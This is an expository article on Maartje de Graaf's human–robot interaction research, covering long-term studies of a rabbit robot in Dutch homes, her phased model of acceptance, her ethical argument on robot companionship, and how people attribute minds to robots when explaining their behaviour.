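# Maartje de Graaf's studies of public attitudes toward robot rights and moral status

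## Maartje de Graaf's career and her studies of robots in homes

Maartje de Graaf (born 1983) is a researcher at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. She works in human–robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people perceive, use and respond to robots. She has placed robots in people's living rooms, asked people to explain why robots do what they do, and surveyed the public on whether robots should have rights. She studies what people believe about robots and how they behave toward them, and none of her studies tests whether a robot has a mind or can suffer.

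De Graaf worked for several companies for six years while studying in the evenings, and earned a business degree in 2005, according to *Dutch people not in favour of humanoid robots*, a 2015 news item from the University of Twente. She then enrolled full-time at Twente and finished a master's in communication in 2011. Twente awarded her a doctorate in June 2015 for *Living with robots*, a thesis on what makes people accept social robots at home. According to Utrecht University, she did postdoctoral work at Twente (2015–2016) and at Brown University in the United States (2017–2018). In those years she also published an essay on the ethics of human–robot relationships and began working with the psychologist Bertram Malle on how people explain robot behaviour. The survey on robot rights came later, at Utrecht.

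Utrecht University now lists her as an associate professor in Human-Centered Computing. Hotelschool The Hague, a Dutch school of hotel management, also names Utrecht as her university in its speaker profile for a keynote on 12 November 2026. Her 2025 papers, listed on Utrecht's research portal, cover how a robot can win back trust after a mistake, chatbots, and robots in child healthcare.

### Moral status and acceptance

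A *social robot* is a robot designed to interact with people by following the rules of human social behaviour. One example is a plastic rabbit that wishes its owner good morning and answers questions.

A being has *moral status* if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas kicking a bicycle wrongs at most its owner. The dog is a *moral patient*, a being that others can wrong. A *moral agent*, such as the person who kicks the dog, can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.

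Philosophers disagree about where moral status comes from. On the *properties approach*, it depends on what a being is like, such as whether it can suffer. A plastic rabbit that feels nothing therefore has no more moral standing than a radio, even if a family is fond of it. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel defend a *social-relational approach*, on which a robot's moral standing depends on how people relate to it, so the family's fondness would count. De Graaf's home studies provide evidence about this fondness, though they cannot settle the philosophical dispute.

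Her term in those studies is *acceptance*. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2018), in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, distinguish it from adoption, the initial decision to get a technology and start using it. Acceptance is the whole process that begins when a person first becomes aware of the technology and ideally ends when its use is part of everyday life. The definition doesn't require affection, so someone can accept a robot by playing the radio through it every morning and still feel nothing for it. One 22-year-old student who was still taking part after six months compared her robot to a toy that becomes boring.

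People can feel affection for a robot they seldom use. In *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) went back to 19 Toronto families who had bought a reading robot for a small child around 2021. Eighteen still had it, although use had dropped sharply after the first year. One parent was reluctant to throw the robot out because doing so would feel like throwing away a gift, "not because we think it is alive". So a person can be attached to a robot without thinking it is alive, let alone that it has moral status.

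### The robots and the homes

In *Adventures of Harvey*, a Twente forerunner of de Graaf's studies, three older people lived for ten days with a Nabaztag, an internet-connected plastic rabbit. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Klamer (2015), in *Sharing a life with Harvey*, then placed a health-promotion robot in older people's homes for three ten-day periods and interviewed them about it. Caleb-Solly, Dogramadzi and colleagues, in *Exploiting Ability for Human Adaptation to Facilitate Improved Human-Robot Interaction and Acceptance*, identify this robot as a Nabaztag too and report that participants judged it more useful, intelligent and sociable after each period. De Graaf's team attributed the rise to the *mere-exposure effect*, the tendency to like a new thing more after encountering it repeatedly. They also concluded that enjoyment and similar "hedonic" factors seemed to matter most for long-term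 acceptance.

For the much larger main study, *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) placed 70 robots with users for up to six months and collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. They used Karotz, another rabbit-shaped robot, which was 30 centimetres high and had moving ears and a light in its belly. It took voice commands, read out news and weather, played the radio and gave reminders. The researchers also had it speak random phrases so that it would seem more autonomous and alive. It spoke no Dutch, so participants needed some English or German.

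Users' evaluations of the robot first fell and later rose. Before adoption, people thought mainly about control, meaning whether they could handle such a device, judging by their experience with other technology. After adoption, usefulness, enjoyment, attractiveness and social presence (the sense that somebody is there) mattered more to them.

De Graaf and her co-authors again point to mere exposure to explain the late rise, but it could also be due to dropout. Participants could stop whenever they liked, and many did. In the interview paper, de Graaf and colleagues remark that after two months the people who rejected the robot had left the study and the rest were more positive about its benefits. Such departures can raise the average rating even if nobody comes to like the robot more. Even if the same individuals gave higher ratings over time, they had chosen to carry on. Living near a robot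 is evidently not enough to make people accept it. *Long-term acceptance of social robots in domestic environments*, the 2016 overview of the Twente studies by de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, opens with the point that the growing presence of robots does not automatically lead people to accept them.

### Six phases, followed through one household

The 2018 paper draws on 97 interviews with 21 participants from the same project, which ran from October 2012 to May 2013. Each participant spoke for one household: eight singles, five couples, five families and three student dorms. De Graaf and colleagues divide acceptance into six phases. The paper quotes one participant, a 24-year-old woman living in a family with older children, often enough that readers can follow her from the third phase to the last.

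In the *expectation* phase, two weeks before the robot arrived, people looked for information and tried to imagine living with it. In the *encounter* phase, on the day it arrived, they talked most about its possible benefits. The *adoption* phase, when they first used the robot seriously, came two weeks later. The 24-year-old woman could not get one function to work and wondered whether she had done something wrong, but she succeeded when she tried again through the menu where she had set a reminder about the garbage. In the *adaptation* phase, at one month, people fitted the robot to their own needs. By then she thought of it as an addition to the household and liked its reminders and the funny things it said.

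*Integration*, at two months, is the phase of routine, when the novelty has worn off. Another woman, aged 32, remarked that she was no longer fully conscious of the robot being there. *Identification*, at six months, is the phase in which a device becomes a personal object and people grow attached to it. The woman of 24 now said that the robot "belongs with us". She compared it to a pet, described it as part of the family and did not want to lose it. (She also called it "he", but not much hangs on that. The interviews were presumably in Dutch, and Dutch speakers routinely use "he" for objects.)

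Her story is the most complete example of the framework, but it is not typical. Only seven of the 21 participants gave an interview at six months. The researchers sorted everything participants told them into 1,663 coded experiences. Emotional attachment made up 8% of those in the last round, or about fifteen remarks from seven people, up from 2% at two months. Remarks about being used to the robot were nearly three times as common. De Graaf and colleagues acknowledge that these participants had not yet fully reached the identification phase, and they warn against tying the phases to fixed dates. The novelty had worn off after about two months, but most participants had not yet formed lasting habits.

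They still conclude that the framework holds, because people mostly talked about experiences that belonged to the phase they were supposed to be in. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers timed the interviews by the phases, built the coding scheme partly from their own descriptions of the phases, and fitted some of the questions to the phase that was due. For example, if an interviewer asks what a regular day with the robot looks like, people will describe routines.

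It is hard to say what would count against the framework, since De Graaf and colleagues allow phases to overlap, repeat and take longer with some technologies than with others. In *Temporal Progression of Four Older Adults through Technology Acceptance Phases* (2024), Baggett, Simecek and colleagues applied the phases to four older Americans who each had a telepresence robot, a video screen on wheels, for seven months. They found that people moved back and forth between phases, and they added a phase of non-use that can begin at any time. It is hard to see this as a refutation, since the original paper allowed for it. The phases do not predict which phase a person will end up in, and are probably best taken as a vocabulary for describing what happens in a home.

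### Why people stopped

All 21 participants gave interviews before the robot came and on the day it arrived. Eighteen did so after two weeks, 17 after a month, 13 after two months and seven after six months. The largest drop came between two and six months, after the novelty had worn off.

De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017), in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, collected reasons for refusing or abandoning the robot across all 70 homes. They advise designers that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over in the short term, and has to do something people need if they are to keep using it. In the 2018 paper, the same team adds that early users want a robot they can predict, and that later users want better social behaviour than Karotz offered.

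The interviews give specific examples, although several of the complaints come from people who kept using the robot. A woman of 55 could not get a weather forecast from it. A man of 31 found its noise annoying at night until he learned how to silence it. A man of 32 found it difficult to make the robot speak Dutch. Participants compared Karotz unfavorably with their phones and tablets from the start, and de Graaf and colleagues concede that most robots of the time added less to a home than the devices already there. They also blame the gap between what people expected and what they got. People gave up Karotz much as they would a household appliance, for reasons unrelated to moral status.

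### People who had no robot

The volunteers in the home study had agreed to live with a robot and received it for free. In *Why Would I Use This in My Home?*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2019) instead surveyed 1,168 people from the general Dutch population. They measured anticipated acceptance, meaning whether respondents expected to accept a social robot at home. The survey built on a 2013 paper by de Graaf and Ben Allouch, *Exploring influencing variables for the acceptance of social robots*, which sorts the possible influences into usefulness, enjoyment, traits of the user, social norms and beliefs about control.

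They analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, in which researchers diagram which attitudes should affect which others, then estimate the strength of each effect and how well the diagram fits the correlations in the data. Normative beliefs, roughly what people think others would approve of, had a strong effect on anticipated acceptance, both directly and through other attitudes. Respondents were also somewhat reluctant to accept social behaviour from a robot. In her thesis, de Graaf similarly found that acceptance among future users was higher when they expected a robot to behave less sociably. Acceptance also rose when they expected it to be enjoyable, raise their status and respect their privacy. The University of Twente reported that a butler was the robot Dutch people most wanted at home.

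In the home study, by contrast, most of the seven people who still had a Karotz after six months said they valued its sociability above its usefulness. Both findings can be true, because the survey covered a very different group, people who were imagining a robot, and experience may change what people want. But the contrast is a reason to be careful with any survey that asks the public about robots few of them have lived with.

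### Attachment, humanlike attributions and cause

De Graaf's thesis reports that people were at first reluctant to form a relationship with a robot and denied that they would, but that some acknowledged a relationship of some kind after living with one for a time. She told the University of Twente that people who know a robot is a programmed machine "seem to 'forget' this" while they interact with it. The interviews only partly support this. Most of the people still taking part at six months expected to miss the robot, and some compared it to a pet. But although the interviewers asked directly whether the robot seemed to have a will or personality of its own, remarks crediting it with a personality made up no more than 3% of what people talked about in any round.

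According to de Graaf's Utrecht University profile, humanlike attributions "correlate positively with long-term acceptance" of robots. According to her profile at Hotelschool The Hague, they "can positively influence" acceptance. The second claim is causal, and the Twente home study cannot support it. Every home got the same rabbit with the same starting set of functions, so there was no comparison group with a less lifelike one. People who saw a personality in Karotz may have kept it for that reason. It is just as possible that people who kept it for the radio grew fond of it over the six months, or that people who enjoy gadgets were more likely both to keep it and to grow fond of it. The survey has the same weakness, since the researcher chooses the direction of the arrows in a structural equation model based on theory. Testing the causal claim would require giving half the homes a Karotz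 that makes its random remarks and half a Karotz that does not, then counting everyone in the results, including those who quit.

The wider evidence suggests that people's tendency to liken a robot to a human or an animal can help or hinder, if it has any effect. Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, reviewed 39 studies of healthcare robots in real homes. In 27 of them, this tendency helped, usually because people became emotionally attached to the robot. In 14, it hindered, because the robot then disappointed people or struck them as uncanny.

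### How far the results carry over

Karotz was a simple machine even for its time, and de Graaf and colleagues call for the study to be repeated with more capable robots. Some of their findings have held up. In the review by Karaosmanoglu and colleagues, users often lost interest as they got to know what a robot could do, and poor performance was a barrier in 23 of the 39 studies. Zhao and McEwen, who borrow de Graaf's identification phase, also found attachment in 12 of their 19 families. When the robot's battery ran flat, one nine-year-old boy cried that the family had killed it. Their figure of 18 robots kept out of 19 does not measure the same thing as de Graaf's seven interviews out of 21, because these families had bought the robot, associated it with a child learning to read, and could keep it on a shelf without using it.

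The Twente team relied on what people told them, so better measurement may also change the findings. *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot How It Evolves over Time* (2024) followed 321 children with a small robot called Cozmo over six waves. It combined the children's own reports with observation because it was unclear whether the two methods produce the same results.

It is even less clear how far the Twente results apply to robots that can hold a conversation. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026) covers five older people with cognitive or psychiatric conditions. When the researchers replaced one person's robot with an identical-looking unit, the counter showing the days since its first activation reset, and the break in continuity confused the person. Karotz, a rabbit that reads out the weather, would be unlikely to raise the question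 of whether a replacement is still the same robot. The robots in the 2026 series went into homes from October 2020, before the language models that can now keep up an open-ended conversation. Of all the Twente results, the dropout figures are the least safe to apply to a robot built on such a model, because so many of the complaints were about things Karotz could not do.

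## Whether a robot can be a friend or a companion

The home interviews could show that some people formed a bond with their Karotz, but not whether such bonds were good for them. De Graaf turned to that question in two papers. In *The ethics of human-robot relationships* (2015), a two-page conference paper, she asked whether it is wrong to deceive people into thinking they can interact meaningfully with a machine, and whether companionship with a robot is desirable. She gave the full argument in *An Ethical Evaluation of Human–Robot Relationships* (2016), concluding that such bonds are acceptable within limits, although a robot cannot be a friend in the fullest sense.

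### The argument, premise by premise

De Graaf's measure is the *good life*, the philosophical term for the most desirable life a person can lead. For Aristotle, such a life consists in flourishing through the exercise of virtue, and friendship is part of it. She wants to know whether a robot can contribute to a life of this kind. Her argument has six steps:

1. People treat social robots as social beings, even when they know how limited the robots are.
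2. The ethics of human–robot relationships should start from this perception.
3. Aristotle's *perfect friendship* requires moral equals who each wish the other well for the other's own sake. Robots cannot return goodwill, so they cannot be friends of this kind.
4. Companionship is about as warm but does not require moral equality. A desire for company is enough.
5. People can benefit from such bonds.
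6. So nothing is intrinsically wrong with them, provided that robots do not replace human relationships.

The first premise is psychological. De Graaf attributes the effect to the robot's body, its apparent autonomy and its use of human social cues. She adds that children can reliably tell living from non-living things by age five but have trouble classifying robots, which suggests to her that social robots form a category of their own.

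For the second premise she draws on *technical mediation*, the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's idea that technologies shape what people do and how they see things, as when a speed bump makes drivers slow down. If he is right, an ethics of robots has to consider what robots do to people as well as what goes on inside the machines. But de Graaf goes further and postulates that ethics should start mainly from people's perception of robots, which does not follow. How a person sees a robot affects what it does to them, but they may be wrong about whether that effect is good for them.

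De Graaf is also inconsistent about her premise that perception is what counts. On that premise, a robot that seemed to show goodwill would be a friend. She explores this possibility, crediting robots with "virtual virtue" and asking designers to create the illusion of it. But in her conclusion she rejects it, because robots "genuinely lack mutuality and reciprocity" whatever their users perceive. She seems right to judge the bond there by what the robot is. Someone who learned that an old friend had never cared about her would think she had been wrong about the friendship all along.

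Companionship, an idea de Graaf takes from Coeckelbergh, requires much less than friendship. Only the human needs to want company, so the bond can be one-sided.

### One woman and her robot

Suppose an 84-year-old woman lives alone, and the only person she sees regularly is her weekly cleaner. Her daughter buys her a talking robot. The woman chats with it every day, knows it is a machine, and is content. De Graaf's argument supports this arrangement, since the robot gives the woman the company she wants and she still sees the cleaner.

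Suppose the care agency hears how well the woman is doing and stops sending the cleaner. She misses the visits at first but gets used to living without them. Or suppose she develops dementia and comes to believe the robot worries about her when she is ill. She is just as content in both cases, but they are much harder to defend.

### The deception objection

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, make the best-known case against robot companions for older people. Their paper *In the hands of machines?* (2006) argues that when a robot makes people feel loved or cared for, it is usually because they mistakenly believe, perhaps unconsciously, that the robot has feelings. The Sparrows think this mistake is bad for two reasons. People have a duty to see the world as it is, and failing to do so is a minor moral failure. More importantly, most people want to have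 friends, not just to believe they have them.

To support the second point, Sparrow and Sparrow use the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives a person a convincing illusion of a better life. Most people would refuse to spend their lives in it, even if they would feel happier. By the same reasoning, a robot that works by illusion does not make the woman better off, and whoever gives it to her for that purpose is manipulating her.

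Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with sociable machines for decades, has a related worry that users often mistakenly believe such machines need care and respond to it (summarised in Coggins 2025, *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*). De Graaf cites her concern that people should think about how much authenticity they want from technology.

De Graaf first replies that people can act as if something were real while knowing that it is not, as children do with dolls. This is a good answer for the woman who knows that her robot is a machine, because she has no false belief to object to. Sparrow and Sparrow allow for people like her in a footnote, but they expect the benefit to be slight, like that of an interesting view from the window. That seems too dismissive, since the Toronto parent was attached to the family's reading robot without thinking that it was alive.

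The reply works less well for the woman with dementia. In a thesis on "quasi-friendships" with robots, Hornsby distinguishes users who are deluded into believing that a robot is their friend from users who play an imaginative game of friendship. The woman with dementia has gone from playing this game to believing that the robot is her friend. De Graaf's point, which she takes from Coeckelbergh, is about healthy people. She accepts that the line between pretence and belief may fade as robots become more sophisticated.

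Her second reply is that humans also perform for each other. People hide their boredom to spare someone's feelings or keep the peace, and de Graaf, following the sociologist Erving Goffman, holds that all human relationships rely on performance. But a person who performs still has an inner life. The cleaner may pretend to enjoy a story she has heard ten times because she is fond of the woman. The robot isn't attentive out of fondness, because existing robots have no feelings, as de Graaf herself accepts.

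Coggins points out that people also stop performing. In Coggins's example, a gay man who passes as straight at the office drops the performance to make a friend, telling one trusted colleague the truth. Coggins argues that every friendship requires some truthful disclosure. A robot cannot make one, because it has had no experiences to disclose. This requirement may not hold for every friendship, since some people become friends over years of shared work while confiding little. Still, the example shows that friendship involves more than performance. Coggins is less fair in listing de Graaf among those who think that a convincing robot really is a friend, because de Graaf's conclusion denies this.

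The last reply is that people deceive each other on purpose, which is worse than deceiving unintentionally. A robot has no intentions, but its makers do, and so may the people who put it in someone's home. Sparrow and Sparrow direct their accusation at these people. For example, de Graaf's own team had the Karotz robot speak random phrases to make it seem more alive.

Coeckelbergh offers a more promising defence in *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care*, where he argues that deception in care is not always wrong. Few people would blame a nurse who stops correcting a confused patient about the year. This could justify leaving the robot with the woman who has dementia, but only if the robot is good for her. Her contentment may not be enough to show that it is.

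### Satisfaction and well-being

De Graaf sets deception aside, saying that there should be no problem as long as the user feels well served by the robot and is satisfied with its behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the account of happiness she adopts at the start of her paper, which corresponds to *objective-list* theories. On these theories, certain things, such as health and friendship, make a person's life go better whether or not the person thinks so, so a satisfied user can still be missing something important.

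Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, uses the same kind of theory to argue against robot carers. He imagines a nursing home with no human staff, where no outsider has visited for five years and the residents talk and laugh with their robot companions. Sparrow grants that the residents may be happier than in an ordinary home, where overworked staff are sometimes rude. He still calls the place a dystopia because the residents lack two objective goods, recognition and respect. People enjoy recognition when others acknowledge them as particular individuals and valued members of a community, and respect when others give their aims equal weight. He also warns that people adapt their hopes to their circumstances, so the contentment of someone with few options is weak evidence that her life is going well.

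If the agency cancels the cleaner and the woman stays content, de Graaf's remark about satisfaction implies that nothing is wrong, but her condition that robots must not replace human relationships implies otherwise. The remark could be read more narrowly, since de Graaf wants to keep the question of well-being separate from that of deception. But she repeats the thought in her conclusion, where robots need only deliver what users *believe* to be appropriate care. She should give up the remark, because only the condition fits the theory of well-being she began with. She can still hold that a robot's company adds something to a life, such as pleasure or relief from boredom, as long as the person does not lose contact with people as a result.

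The woman's own wishes still matter. Sparrow and Sparrow propose that informed older people should deliberate and vote on such uses of robots, with realistic alternatives on offer. To test the woman's preference fairly, someone should ask her to choose between the robot and the cleaner, not between the robot and nobody.

### The harms de Graaf concedes

De Graaf agrees with Sparrow and Sparrow that robots might reduce human contact. Many older people are already isolated, and if technology looks after them, human carers may no longer need to visit. She also worries that people who get used to a robot's narrow emotional range will lower their standards of friendship and become less willing to deal with the complexity of real relationships. One-sided bonds also create psychological dependence, which she thinks robot makers are likely to exploit. She adds that these companies often sponsor research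 on innovations and assume that the consequences will be good.

Some of these worries are better supported than others. De Graaf bases the worry about declining social skills largely on research about internet, social media and smartphone use, which is only indirect evidence about robots. The case for reduced human contact is stronger, because ordinary cost-cutting could be enough to cause it. Sparrow and Sparrow report that staff generally account for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, so managers have a strong incentive to replace people with robots if they can.

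The best evidence on dependence comes from studies of chatbots. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, 2022) analysed 582 Reddit posts about the companion chatbot Replika and found that some users became emotionally dependent on it and felt that it had needs they must meet. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of 1,131 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, people who used chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, especially if they had little human support. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek out chatbots, so this doesn't show that chatbots cause unhappiness, but it is a reason not to assume that isolated people will benefit most.

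*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends the design principle of "ease of exit", which lets users pause, reset or end the relationship without pressure. The same principle would suit robots, though it is only a partial remedy.

### Why she leaves moral standing unsettled

Perfect friendship requires the friends to be moral equals, so de Graaf has to ask what moral standing robots have. She calls her discussion of that question inconclusive and moves on to companionship, which does not depend on the answer.

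De Graaf's evidence includes two findings that are compatible, although they seem to point in opposite directions. Owners of robotic pets attributed agency and social standing to them but seldom moral standing. In another study, people blamed a robot more for failing to act in a moral dilemma than for acting, the opposite of how they judged a human. The first finding concerns whether a robot is a moral patient and the second whether it is a moral agent, but de Graaf discusses both under the heading of moral agency. Findings like these cannot settle whether a robot can be a friend or companion, because they only show what people believe. De Graaf also suggests that people need to see robots as a new species and consider them conscious, a page after stating that existing robots are not sentient.

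De Graaf can reasonably leave the question open, since she is asking whether robots are good for people. But the answer would matter if a robot could be wronged, because the woman might then owe her companion something, and switching it off whenever it bored her could be cruel.

### More favourable views

The philosopher John Danaher thinks robots might be friends even in Aristotle's sense. In a 2017 essay for IEET, an institute for technology ethics, he lists four conditions that philosophers often set for such friendship: shared values, honesty, equality and varied interaction. Robots might one day meet them by becoming conscious. But he also argues that consistent behaviour could be enough, because people can't access their friends' inner lives and can only go by how they behave. He defends the same conclusion in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019).

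This argument conflates how people judge whether someone is a friend with what makes someone a friend. A forged banknote is still forged even if no shopkeeper can detect it. Friendly behaviour is evidence of goodwill in other people, but in current robots it is evidence that someone designed them to seem friendly.

Danaher's second argument, which does not depend on the first, is that people also value friends for pleasure or usefulness, and such friendships can be one-sided, so a robot could be this kind of friend. Soldiers in Iraq, for example, gave a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer a military funeral with a 21-gun salute. This kind of friendship is close to de Graaf's idea of companionship, but Danaher is more hopeful about its effect on human relationships. If a robot took over some of the woman's care, she would depend less on her daughter and the two could meet more as equals. He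 calls the fear of forced replacement fanciful because he doubts that anyone will make people interact only with robots. However, the woman can lose human contact without anyone forcing her, as when the agency cancels the cleaner.

Prescott and Robillard (2020), in *Are friends electric?*, question whether Aristotle's ideal of friendship is the right benchmark. People value many unequal relationships, including those with dogs and with the vulnerable people they care for. In response to the charge that robots deceive people, they point out that audiences enjoy actors without being fooled by them. The comparison with dogs is weaker than it seems, because a dog can be pleased to see its owner. But their main point holds, because a bond can be worth having even if it falls far short of perfect friendship.

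They conclude that there is an initial case for exploring what robots could do for socially isolated people. The evidence they cite is encouraging but limited. In one care home, Sony's robot dog Aibo reduced loneliness about as much as a real dog did. Of the 95 studies in a review of social robots and older people, only nine reported an effect on relationships, and two of those reported less loneliness. Another review, of randomised trials, found some benefits but no robust effect when it pooled the results. De Graaf's fifth premise, that people *can* benefit, is therefore plausible, but nobody could promise the woman's daughter that the robot will help.

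### Reciprocity between people and a chatbot

De Graaf later studied reciprocity again, this time with a chatbot. In *Developing a Social Support Framework*, Pan and de Graaf (2025) analysed 496 posts and 20,494 comments from the largest Replika community on Reddit. They sorted the support users described into 27 subcategories under five types: functional, informational, emotional, esteem and network support. They also recorded whether the user or the chatbot gave the support, since it went both ways. A core part of the relationship was "user teaching chatbot", in which people guided and refined how Replika learned. Subscription services and the chatbot's displays of affection were controversial.

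The study does not overturn the premise that robots lack reciprocity. Perfect friendship requires goodwill on both sides, and users' posts cannot show that Replika wishes anyone well. De Graaf had already accepted in 2016 that people feel such bonds to be mutual. The study adds detail about what users put into these bonds, which makes "one-sided" a misleading description of the exchange, even if only one side cares about it. It cannot show how common such bonds are, since people who post in a Replika community are probably more involved with the chatbot than most users.

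It is also unclear who benefits when a user teaches Replika. A friend benefits from learning something, but here the gain may go to the user, who gets a better chatbot, or to the company that sells it. In *Grooming an ideal chatbot by training the algorithm*, Pan, Fortunati and Edwards studied a Replika community and interpreted this training as user labour that is open to exploitation. On that reading, the users' side of the relationship is an example of the commercial exploitation de Graaf warned about in 2016.

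## How people attribute minds to robots

De Graaf bases her argument about companionship on the claim that people treat social robots as social beings. She and Malle looked for evidence of this in how people explain what robots do. Someone who says that a robot vacuum cleaner turned back "because it wanted to recharge" has described it as having a desire. This is an example of *mind attribution*, which means describing or treating something as having beliefs, desires, feelings or other mental states. Brown University, where Malle works, lists their papers on the subject from 2017, 2018 and 2019.

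### Malle's theory of explanation

According to Malle, people explain behaviour differently depending on whether they think it was intentional. If a nurse drops a cup, they look for a *cause*, such as a wet handle. If she brings a patient tea when he asked for coffee, they assume she meant to and look for her *reasons*, the beliefs and desires she acted on. They may also mention what led to those reasons, such as her training, which Malle calls the *causal history of reasons*, or an *enabling factor*, something that allowed her to succeed.

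The tea comes from a situation that de Graaf and Malle used in their experiments. A robot nurse is looking after an older man with high blood pressure, and when he asks for a second coffee it gives him tea. Every type of explanation that fits a human nurse has a counterpart for the robot:

| Type of explanation | Human nurse | Robot nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Cause (of dropping a cup) | Her hand slipped on the wet handle. | Its gripper slipped on the wet handle. |
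| Reason: belief | She knew he had high blood pressure. | It knew he had high blood pressure. |
| Reason: desire | She wanted to protect his heart. | It wanted to protect his heart. |
| Causal history of reasons | She trained on a heart ward. | Its programmers gave it dietary rules. |
| Enabling factor | There was tea in the kitchen. | There was tea in the kitchen. |

When people explain an action, they can name the mental state behind it or leave it out. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, call this the linguistic form of an explanation. If someone explains a nurse's action by saying "She knew he had high blood pressure", the explanation is *marked*, because it contains the word "knew". "He had high blood pressure" is *unmarked*, but it still implies that the nurse knew, because it could not have been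 her reason otherwise. "To protect his heart" likewise implies that she wanted to protect it. An unmarked explanation can therefore still reveal that the speaker has inferred a mental state.

This inference is less reliable when the explanation is about a machine. "The heating came on because the room was cold" has the same form, but few people who say it think the thermostat has beliefs. Someone who says a sprinkler comes on "to keep the lawn green" is probably talking about the gardener's purpose. So when a person says the robot brought tea because the man had high blood pressure, they may be attributing a belief to the robot or only describing what triggered its action.

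De Graaf and Malle applied the theory to machines in *How people explain action (and autonomous intelligent systems should too)* (2017). According to Miller's summary in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they argue that people assign humanlike traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect these agents to explain themselves in the terms people use for human behaviour. The paper's title also recommends that machines do so, which could be bad advice even if the prediction is true.

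### Do people explain robots as they explain humans?

To compare explanations of human and robot behaviour fairly, researchers need behaviours that people see in much the same way whether a human or a robot performs them. In one of de Graaf and Malle's situations, a robot assistant that is asked to fetch the director's lunch answers, "Not now, please." If people find this more surprising from a robot than from a human, they may explain it differently for that reason alone.

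De Graaf and Malle began by collecting ratings of human and robot behaviours in *People's judgments of human and robot behaviors* (2018). Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues report in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (2024) that the study's 239 participants each judged either humans or robots. They rated how intentional and desirable each behaviour was from −5 to 5, and how surprising it was from 0 to 7. Some behaviours received similar ratings for humans and robots, while others did not.

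It is hard to guess how much more or less surprising people will find a behaviour when a robot performs it instead of a human. When Wachowiak and colleagues gave the same descriptions to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, its ratings correlated strongly with people's ratings of robots and with their ratings of humans. But GPT-4 tended to give a behaviour the same score whether a robot or a human performed it, and its scores had almost no relation to the differences between people's ratings of the two (a correlation of 0.03). This supports de Graaf and Malle's decision to measure such differences before comparing explanations.

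De Graaf and Malle examined how people explain robot behavior in *People's explanations of robot behavior subtly reveal mental state inferences* (2019), which had 126 participants. Thellman and de Graaf cite it as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use to explain humans, including beliefs, desires and the causal history of reasons. De Graaf and Malle also proposed a category for explanations that refer to a robot's programming.

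Explanations that cite a robot's programming are hard to classify under the theory. The programming can be part of the causal history of the robot's reasons, much as training is for the nurse, and the speaker may still credit the robot with a mind. But "it was just programmed to" can also mean that the robot had no reasons at all.

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, found that most of the explanations people expected from household robots were mentalistic, even for the robot that looked least like a person. They showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots: a machine with a single gripper arm, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. Each participant wrote the explanations they would expect from the robot for ten actions, giving 1,800 in total. The share that implied mental capacities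 was 64% for the gripper-arm robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine.

These percentages depend on how the researchers treated wording that doesn't name a mental state. Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as crediting the robot with perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as crediting it with a desire. Such explanations may imply a mind no more than the ones about the thermostat and the sprinkler do. They did not count explanations that mentioned sensors or scanning, which were most common for the least humanlike robot, and they suspect that people chose those words to resist treating it as humanlike. The true share of mind attribution is therefore probably lower than their figures, although some answers included "the robot knows" or "the robot wants."

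In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) used a different method and also found that people judge humans and robots very similarly. They showed 90 university students pictures of a person or a humanoid robot, both called Ellis, doing eight things in a kitchen. The students rated how plausible seven ready-made types of explanation were, instead of writing their own. Their ratings for the person and the robot did differ systematically on explanations based on goals and lasting dispositions.

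The descriptions may have contributed to this similarity. Students read that Ellis "lies about having cooked the dinner", is happy to be in the kitchen or is frustrated over cooking. These sentences already describe the robot as having a mind, and students who doubted that had little opportunity to say so.

People lean toward mechanical explanations of a robot's behaviour when offered them as an alternative to mental ones. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, participants saw photographs of the humanoid robot iCub and rated mentalistic explanations of its behaviour against mechanistic ones, somewhat favouring the mechanistic ones overall. Perhaps people use mental terms by default because they are short and familiar, and drop them when a mechanical description is just as easy to give.

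The broadest overview of this research is a 2022 review of 155 studies by Sam Thellman, de Graaf and Tom Ziemke. They found that people attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. This is compatible with the finding that people use the same kinds of explanation for robots and humans, since they can use them to different degrees. The three researchers also recommend a common vocabulary, because they think "mind perception", "anthropomorphism" and several other terms used in the field describe one phenomenon.

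### Talking about a mind and believing in one

People can explain a robot's behavior by its beliefs without thinking that it really has any. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for treating something as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. In his example of a person playing chess against a computer, the player's best hope is to predict the computer's move by working out which would be most rational. The player can do this without deciding whether the computer really wants to win. Thellman and colleagues make the same point with Donald Duck, whose anger viewers understand without believing that he exists.

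Someone who says that the robot nurse "knew" about the man's blood pressure may mean it literally, may mean that the information was in its database, or may be going along with a story, as people do with dolls. People would use the same words in all three cases, so researchers cannot distinguish them by counting mentalistic explanations.

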